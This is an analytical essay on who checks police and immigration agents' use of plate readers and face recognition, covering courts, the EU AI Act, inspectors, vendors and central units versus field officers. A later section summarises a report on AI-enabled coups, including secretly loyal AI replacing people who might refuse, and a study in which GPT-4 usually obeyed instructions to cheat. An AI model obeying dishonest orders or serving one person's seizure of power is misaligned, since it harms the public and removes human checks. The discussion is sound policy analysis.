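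### Searches that no judge sees

Hill could examine the deputy's search because Kyle's lawyers knew about it. A defendant who thinks police violated the Fourth Amendment can ask the judge to exclude the evidence, and the judge then reviews what the officer did. If the police report says only that officers "developed a suspect", the defence lawyer won't know from it that there was a search to challenge. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the defence, but a search that pointed to the right person doesn't obviously help. A prosecutor who knows about the search may therefore not think to disclose it, and others may never have heard of it.

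Suppose a city's police run 10,000 searches. Two hundred contribute to criminal charges, half of those appear in the case file, and defence lawyers challenge one in ten of the searches they can see. A judge then examines ten searches, or one in 1,000.

They are also unrepresentative, because all ten led to a suspect. When an officer looks up his ex-girlfriend's plate 69 times, prosecutors never charge her, so no judge hears a motion about those searches. A court may try the officer if somebody finds the searches in the log, but that depends on the log, not the Fourth Amendment.

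Some defendants discover undisclosed searches. The fire marshal's Clearview search for New York detectives came out in the student's criminal case. Mealey's' *Defendant In Murder Case Says Law Enforcement Unfairly Using Flock Surveillance* (2026) reports that a man facing murder charges in California has sued Flock and two law enforcement officials, alleging that they withheld plate data from the court trying him. His allegations suggest that defence lawyers now see the vendor's records as a place to look for what the police left out.

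When a challenge succeeds, the prosecution loses evidence, but the judge's order doesn't discipline the officer who ran the search. If a driver sues a local officer for damages, the officer can claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier rulings clearly established that their conduct was illegal. That is hard to show while courts disagree about plate searches.

### People who watch immigration agents

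Immigration agents may photograph people who follow and film them, scan those people's faces or note their license plates. Usually no criminal case follows in which a lawyer could challenge the search, so anyone who wants a judge to review it has to sue.

When an agent points a phone at an observer, the observer at least knows that something happened, whereas the Norfolk drivers had no reason to think the police had ever looked them up. But a plaintiff who wants a judge to forbid future scans must show a real and immediate threat of another one. Someone who plans to keep watching agents can show this more easily than someone who was scanned once at a bus stop.

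Suing an individual federal agent for money is even harder. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper seek damages from a Border Patrol agent he accused of using excessive force and retaliating against him for complaining. Observers therefore mostly sue the agency and ask a court to change its practices.

Such a lawsuit can be useful before anyone wins it, because the agency has to produce records. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records from an observers' case in Maine show how data ICE keeps on its "subjects" can feed screening at the border. Someone an agent records in the street could then be questioned months later when returning from a holiday. An audit of the scan alone would miss this, because the consequence occurs in another agency's system.

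### Laws that name an approver

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more specific than most laws about who must agree to a search. Its rules on face recognition depend on when the comparison happens.

| Use by police | Who must agree | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Live scanning of crowds | A court or independent authority, before use. In an emergency, police may start first and must ask within 24 hours | Since February 2025 |
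| Searching recorded images for a known suspect or convicted person | A court or administrative authority, before use or within 48 hours | From December 2027 |
| Searching recorded images to put a first name to a suspect | Nobody outside the police, if facts tie the person directly to the offence | No approval duty |
| Scanning a person during an identity check | Whoever national law names | No approval duty under the Act |

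Police may use live scanning only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim, stopping an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime, and only where national law allows it.

The lower half of the table covers the two uses that matter most in the move to the field. A detective with a still of a shop thief is trying to make an initial identification of a suspect, so the approval duty for recorded images would usually not apply. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, police also need no prior authorisation under it to identify someone who refuses or is unable to give a name during an identity check. London's officers are testing almost exactly this on their phones, although the Act doesn't bind them because Britain has left the EU.

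The Act's rules on human oversight are more demanding. The people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias and overrule it. For remote face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much like the New York desk's double check. A country can exempt its police from this rule if it considers it disproportionate. The Act also excludes military systems, including targeting aids.

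Police don't yet have to follow these oversight rules. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including face recognition, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. The delay gives regulators more time to write standards that companies can follow, but police forces will keep buying tools and forming habits in the meantime.

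Since 2021, Massachusetts's police reform law has normally required an officer who wants a face search to get a judge's order and send a written request to the state police, the vehicle registry or the FBI. In effect, searches must go through a central unit. The judge decides whether specific facts make the result relevant to a criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than a warrant requires. Police can skip the order in an emergency or to identify a dead person. As a result, an officer can't get a quick answer about a stranger who merely won't give a name.

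Virginia's 2025 plate-reader law shortened storage in Norfolk from 30 days to 21 and barred police from sharing data with federal agencies or other states. An officer in Norfolk with a login can still search the data without asking a judge or a supervisor. Numerous Virginia agencies have already broken the sharing ban, according to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*. Legislators can't easily see these violations because data can leave the state without anyone in the capital approving it.

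Local politicians can also get rid of the tool, which is a cruder remedy. More than 80 American cities have cancelled plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them, according to Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*. Every operator in the city then loses the tool, including those who were using it to find stolen cars. These decisions don't always hold, as Alameda's ban on face recognition showed.

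### Inspectors who read individual files

An inspector can examine a search that never led to a charge, which a criminal court can't. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties was the main place inside the US Department of Homeland Security for people stopped or detained by immigration agents to complain. In March 2025 the department moved to eliminate that office and two others, which handled complaints about detention and about immigration applications. The three had roughly 300 staff. A spokeswoman described them as "internal adversaries" that slowed down operations. After civil rights groups sued, the department said it would keep performing the functions the law requires, with far fewer people.

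The cuts came just before agents began scanning faces in large numbers. The complaint office could take up one person's case and ask the agency for its records, though it could not have reviewed 100,000 scans and its critics had long called it slow. A person the app misidentifies can still write to the department's inspector general or to a member of Congress, but handling such complaints is not the main job of either.

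Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner still oversees individual requests. A police officer who wants to know where a phone has been must apply to an independent office, which approves or refuses the application. In urgent cases a senior officer in the force can approve it instead. The commissioner's inspectors later visit the force and read individual applications, including the reasons officers gave. If they find a serious error, the commissioner must tell the person affected when doing so is in the public interest, and that person can then go to a special tribunal.

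That duty partly solves the problem of undisclosed searches, because people can find out about a search without being charged. The arrangement depends on a written application for every request, which suits phone records better than street stops. It also covers only the powers Parliament assigned to the commissioner, which don't include scanning a face with a phone.

In the United States the closest equivalent was the Justice Department lawyers' review of FBI searches.

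### Can the supplier say no?

A vendor can act against an individual operator faster than any court because it runs the servers and can lock an account the same day, as Flock's compulsory controls now allow. However, the vendor's customer is the operator's employer, which may make the vendor reluctant to act.

*Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) describes a resident who asked the campus police at the College of William & Mary how they shared Flock data. The chief, Don Butler, passed the question to the company because he wanted to answer correctly. A Flock vice president sent back talking points that Butler could forward to residents unchanged, but they did not directly address the question. A college spokesman called the exchange standard and said the police sometimes rely on Flock's experts for technical answers. If so,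 residents' ability to check on the police depended on what Flock chose to explain.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals ruling still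 stood in mid-November.

The government has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's board, and a commander can't base plans on a tool that its maker might restrict mid-operation. But under the ruling, a supplier's power to refuse becomes a reason to exclude it, and that power is what would make the supplier a check. Other companies will notice this, and the Pentagon also had other suppliers to turn to.

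Anthropic's conditions would in any case have restricted kinds of use, such as mass surveillance, rather than individual searches. Checking whether an analyst had a good reason to look up a particular person requires access to the records, which the supplier may not have on a classified network.

### Removed, bypassed or overwhelmed

These outside checks, and the internal ones they depend on, have failed in different ways.

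| What happened to the check | Cases | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Officials removed it | Homeland Security's complaint offices; the Pentagon's civilian harm programme | Often an announcement or a news story |
| Somebody went around it | The fire marshal's search in New York; data leaving Virginia; searches left out of police reports | Usually nothing until a leak, a lawsuit or an audit |
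| Volume overwhelmed it | Plate-search logs that nobody read | Records that look complete |

The EU's postponement is hard to place. Legislators delayed the rules on purpose, but nobody lost a protection that was already working.

Giving a tool to field operators does not explain the deliberate removals. The administration could have closed Homeland Security's oversight offices even if a dozen central analysts had run every face search. Wide access contributes more to the other failures, because there are more colleagues to ask for a favour and more searches to review.

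The remedies differ as well. Hiring more people to review the NYPD's own searches would not have exposed the marshal's search, because he ran it on another department's account. A rule that every police report must list the searches behind it might have exposed it. When nobody reads a department's search log, such a rule helps only in the few cases that reach a court, and the department needs either more people reading the log or fewer searches.

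Removing an inspector also makes the other failures harder to find. After an agency closes its complaint office, it will probably record fewer complaints even if its officers behave no better.

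## Is a central unit the safer arrangement?

A central unit can fail the people who depend on it, and its staff can do more harm under orders than most lone officers do for private reasons. Returning a tool to a central unit can still look like the obvious remedy, because as the tool spreads, officers have more colleagues to ask for a favour and reviewers have more searches to read.

### The man on the spot

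The economist Friedrich Hayek opposed planning an economy from the centre in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He accepted that chosen experts may know the science best, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are sailing half empty. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central planner, because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter. The planner therefore has to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". Hayek added that this person needs to know something about the wider economy, and that prices supply this information in a very compressed form.

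A phone app does something similar for a police officer. She can see how a stranger is behaving, and the app shows her that he is wanted in another city. If she had to go through a central desk, she would need to write down what she had noticed, and she would leave most of it out.

The comparison breaks down because a shipper who ignores prices loses his own money, whereas a wrong match mostly harms the stranger. The officer also gets no signal of how much the stranger minds being scanned. Hayek's argument is a good reason to give her information, but a weaker reason to leave her unsupervised.

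American soldiers in Afghanistan had a more practical complaint about the centre, according to The New Republic's *Boondoggle Goes Boom*. One brigade moved into a district of Kandahar in July 2011. The Army's central intelligence system, DCGS-A, was supposed to show commanders where the insurgents were, but analysts spent about a day and a half trying to make one map with it. In November, roadside bombs killed four of the brigade's soldiers in five days. One analyst emailed software companies for help, and a Palantir representative came to the base. The analyst said the representative produced ten times more information in three hours, including the insurgents' pattern of movement. The region's senior intelligence officer asked for Palantir's software, which would have cost $2.5 million. The Army refused and sent more DCGS-A equipment and staff.

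Other units had similar experiences. The Philippine Star's *Special ops troops using flawed intel software* (2015) reports that the Army approved only two of the requests for Palantir from special operations troops, both after members of Congress stepped in. The Army told The Washington Times (2013) that it had approved nine of 13 earlier requests and that Palantir did a narrower job than DCGS-A, the Army's own intelligence system. Dilanian's *US Army leaders defend flawed intelligence system* (2014) reports that the Army's testers judged DCGS-A "not operationally effective" in 2012 and that it had cost $4 billion. The Pentagon had spent about $35 million on Palantir for the Marines and some Army units. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that the Army had broken the law requiring it to consider commercial products before seeking a replacement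 for DCGS-A.

Most of the people asking for Palantir were intelligence analysts, not riflemen, so the episode offers little evidence about giving such a tool to every soldier. The three-hour map was a sales demonstration, and nobody has shown that it would have saved lives. But the Army's central office stuck with a bad tool for years, partly because its staff didn't have to rely on it in Kandahar and the analysts there weren't allowed to buy anything else.

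### Speed and equal service

A central unit with limited staff has to choose whom to help. A murder squad will usually get an answer, while a small-town officer investigating a stolen van may not bother to ask.

*Law Enforcement’s Use of State Databases* (Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, 2013) examined a loosely controlled police database and a strictly controlled one. In the year to June 2012, more than 11,000 police staff made about 3.8 million queries on the first, the state's driver's licence website. The second let police forces share reports of crimes, but state law limited it to certified users and six purposes, and only 62 people searched it that year, a total of 333 times. Only 150 of the state's roughly 435 police agencies had ever had access, so officers in the rest could not look up a suspect whom the next county had already reported. Forces joined voluntarily, which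 may explain some of the low use, but the auditor thought the combined protections might be limiting the system's value for public safety. The protections also didn't prevent all misuse, as some officers used the system for gun permit checks, which the law did not allow.

Wide access also helps novices more than experts if the tool only gives advice, as in the economic model. But these benefits go to officers, and the uneven phone scans in South Wales suggest that the people they look up don't necessarily get equal treatment.

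### Who can refuse

A ruler who wants to do something illegal usually needs many people to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could end this dependence by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials who might refuse. They worry about AI that is loyal to one person, openly or secretly, and about a small group having sole access to the strongest systems. They suggest, among other remedies, sharing such capabilities among several independent bodies.

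Their report concerns AI far more capable than a phone app, but ordinary tools can also reduce a leader's dependence on others. A police chief who wanted to identify everyone at a protest once needed dozens of officers to go through photographs, and any of them could have refused or called a newspaper. With face recognition, one person can do the work in an afternoon.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how readily people and machines refuse dishonest instructions. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, and some wrote instructions for an agent to report on their behalf. Human agents received a bonus for following the instructions. When told to cheat outright, people complied 42% of the time and the AI model GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation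 to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a game about tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%.

People were also more willing to ask for cheating when they could be vague about it. About 95% were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only about 15% were when they could set a dial between accuracy and profit and let the machine report. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to each instruction sharply reduced the cheating, but in a police force or an army, the person giving the order may also control whether the software includes such a ban. The models in these experiments are now old, and misreporting a die roll for a few cents is very different from giving an illegal order.

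If an order needs ten people and each independently has a 42% chance of complying, all ten will comply about once in 5,900 attempts. But ten copies of the same model will tend to make the same choice, so their decisions are closer to one decision than to ten.

Giving many officers access to a tool preserves their power to block a job by refusing only if the job needs many people. Suppose a chief wants a political rival's number plate looked up, which takes one person, and one in 100 people in the force would agree to do it. In a central unit of 20 analysts, the chance that at least one would agree is 18%. Among 10,000 officers with logins, somebody almost certainly would. Wider access therefore makes it easier to find someone willing, although it also creates more witnesses who understand what the tool can do.

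Spreading the tool more widely is a better safeguard when it goes to people the chief doesn't command. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) similarly argues that dividing a state's powers helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to a few companies deciding, in the name of safety, who may work with the most advanced AI. He wants a well-funded public research effort outside those companies, which would be a stronger counterweight than more accounts with them.

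Clearview's software once helped a defendant in Florida. Prosecutors said that Andrew Conlyn had been driving in a 2017 crash that killed his friend. Police video showed a man who had pulled Conlyn from the car and said Conlyn was the passenger. Conlyn's lawyers spent years looking for this man. In 2022, Clearview's chief executive agreed to a search on condition that Conlyn talk to the press if it worked, according to Biometric Update. The search helped prove Conlyn's innocence, and Clearview began offering access to public defenders to "balance the scales of justice". Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society said the company was only trying to counter bad publicity, according to a news summary by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Critics quoted by The Marshall Project (2023) doubted that the software would ever undo as many bad arrests as it produces. They may be right about the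 totals, but without the search Conlyn's lawyers would have had to keep looking for the witness.

### Twelve cases and 665

Going by misuse figures, a central unit seems much safer. In 2013 the inspector general of the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, reported 12 substantiated cases of deliberate misuse since January 2003. *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases*, an Associated Press investigation carried by CBS News, counted over 325 firings, suspensions and resignations for database misuse by police from 2013 to 2015. It also counted over 250 reprimands or similar penalties, and over 90 cases where the records didn't specify the discipline. That is at least 665 cases in three years, or about 220 a year, compared with roughly one a year at the NSA.

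To compare the rates of misuse, we need to know how many people had access to each system, and the NSA's letter doesn't include that number. If about 700,000 state and local police officers had access to these databases, the police rate was about one case per 3,200 officers a year. The NSA's rate was lower only if more than about 3,500 people could use its systems. It may well have been lower, but nobody outside the agency can check. The police figure is no more certain, because some states and departments gave the AP incomplete records or none.

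The NSA and the police also caught offenders in different ways. Five of the NSA's 12 cases came to light through a polygraph test or the employee's own admission, and four through audits of search logs. One audit caught a man within four days of his searching for his former girlfriend's email addresses. Another employee listened to women's phone calls for about five years, until one of them grew suspicious. Police officers don't normally face repeated polygraphs, so their departments probably miss cases that the NSA would find. On the other hand, a police officer's former wife may notice that he knows too much, while a foreigner will rarely find out that an NSA employee has played back their calls.

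Nine of the 12 NSA cases happened at foreign sites, and according to emptywheel (2013), a blog on surveillance, other agencies' staff were responsible for half of the 12. This suggests that misuse is more common farther from headquarters, unless most of the people with access worked abroad.

Estimates of misuse in Minnesota depend heavily on what counts as misuse. Investigations of the licence website found 88 misusers in one year, or 0.8% of users. The auditor's check of the logs found questionable searches by more than half of users. It flagged people who looked up others with their own surname, or who searched for far more women than men or the reverse. Some such searches are legitimate, since a Minnesota officer called Johnson will look up many other Johnsons as part of the job. The auditor's staff told the Minnesota Legislature (2013) that they had not determined which of the flagged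 searches were misuse, so the true share could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) reports that the state, when asked about discipline between 2013 and 2015, disclosed only "a small handful" of cases.

The NSA's 12 cases of deliberate misuse also leave out everything its staff did on instruction. For three decades until 1975, telegraph companies gave the agency copies of international telegrams, including Americans' messages, and by the end its analysts were reading about 150,000 a month. After 2001 the agency collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this. A police officer who stalks a former girlfriend does terrible harm to one family, but a central programme can reach millions of people, most of whom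 suffer no visible harm, never learn of it and so don't complain. Wide access doesn't prevent this kind of abuse, since an agency can also order thousands of field operators to scan people.

### When finance left the computer department

Spreadsheets offer a longer record of a tool moving from specialists to other users. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak credits the Californian hackers of the 1970s, who wanted small, cheap computers to replace large companies' mainframes, with the movement that led to the Apple II. He hopes AI will be dispersed in a similar way. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, was released for the Apple II in 1979. A manager who had waited for the data-processing department to run a forecast could now do it at a desk, with no programmer to check the formulas.

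Researchers later audited spreadsheets that companies were using. Raymond Panko collected these audits and found that roughly nine in ten spreadsheets contained at least one error. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson found errors in about 1% to 2% of formulas in a sample of 50 spreadsheets. The two results are consistent, because at a 1% error rate a spreadsheet of 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing a mistake, and one of 500 formulas almost certainly contains one. But nobody audited the old departments' programs in the same way. A forecast with a small mistake may also be better than a perfect one that arrives after the decision.

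Central review can miss serious mistakes. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. Its staff had been measuring the risk with a spreadsheet model and copying figures into it by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model. The error did not cause the trades, but it helped hide how risky they were.

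Companies began to control their spreadsheets after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American executives vouch for their financial controls. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, told the largest banks to have policies for risk units that rely on spreadsheets. Under such policies, a bank typically lists its important files, ranks them by how much damage an error could do, records changes and has a second person test the formulas. Staff can still use spreadsheets for minor tasks without approval. These controls arrived more than 20 years after VisiCalc, and they depend on staff admitting that a file is important.

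### Simple checks in the field, consequential ones at the desk

Police forces could divide their searches in much the same way.

| Search | Who runs it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A person in front of the officer who can't or won't give a name | Officer | The officer can ask questions and take a better photograph |
| A blurred still from a shop camera | Central unit | A match could lead to the arrest of somebody who isn't there to object |
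| A third search for the same person in a month | Central unit | Each search looks routine, but together they may be stalking |
| Everybody at a protest | Central unit, with outside approval | One decision affects thousands of people |

In the earlier invented example, 20 analysts handled 200 searches a day, and officers made 10,000 a day once they had the tool on their phones. The same 20 analysts could handle the most consequential 2% of those searches. If the rules sent 10% to the analysts' desk, it would need 100 analysts. Without them, a long queue would form, and officers would look for ways around it.

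Officers would also try to make consequential searches look simple. The American cell in Syria avoided closer review by labelling its strikes self-defence. So software should separate simple searches from consequential ones wherever it can. It can count repeat searches and long lists, but it can't determine whether a stranger refused to give a name. The Minnesota auditor thought police chiefs were best placed to check that, since they know who was on duty and what the work was. Miami-Dade's police audit searches every quarter and can pick officers at random to explain theirs.

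The division can also be made by type of record. The Minnesota auditor advised giving fewer users access to old licence photographs, but did not suggest closing the whole database. The FBI similarly has specific approval rules for searches about Americans.

A mixed design still leaves the most consequential searches with a small group that answers to the chief, which makes it easier for the chief to order a search on a rival. That group therefore needs a reviewer who has direct access to its log and whom the chief can't dismiss.
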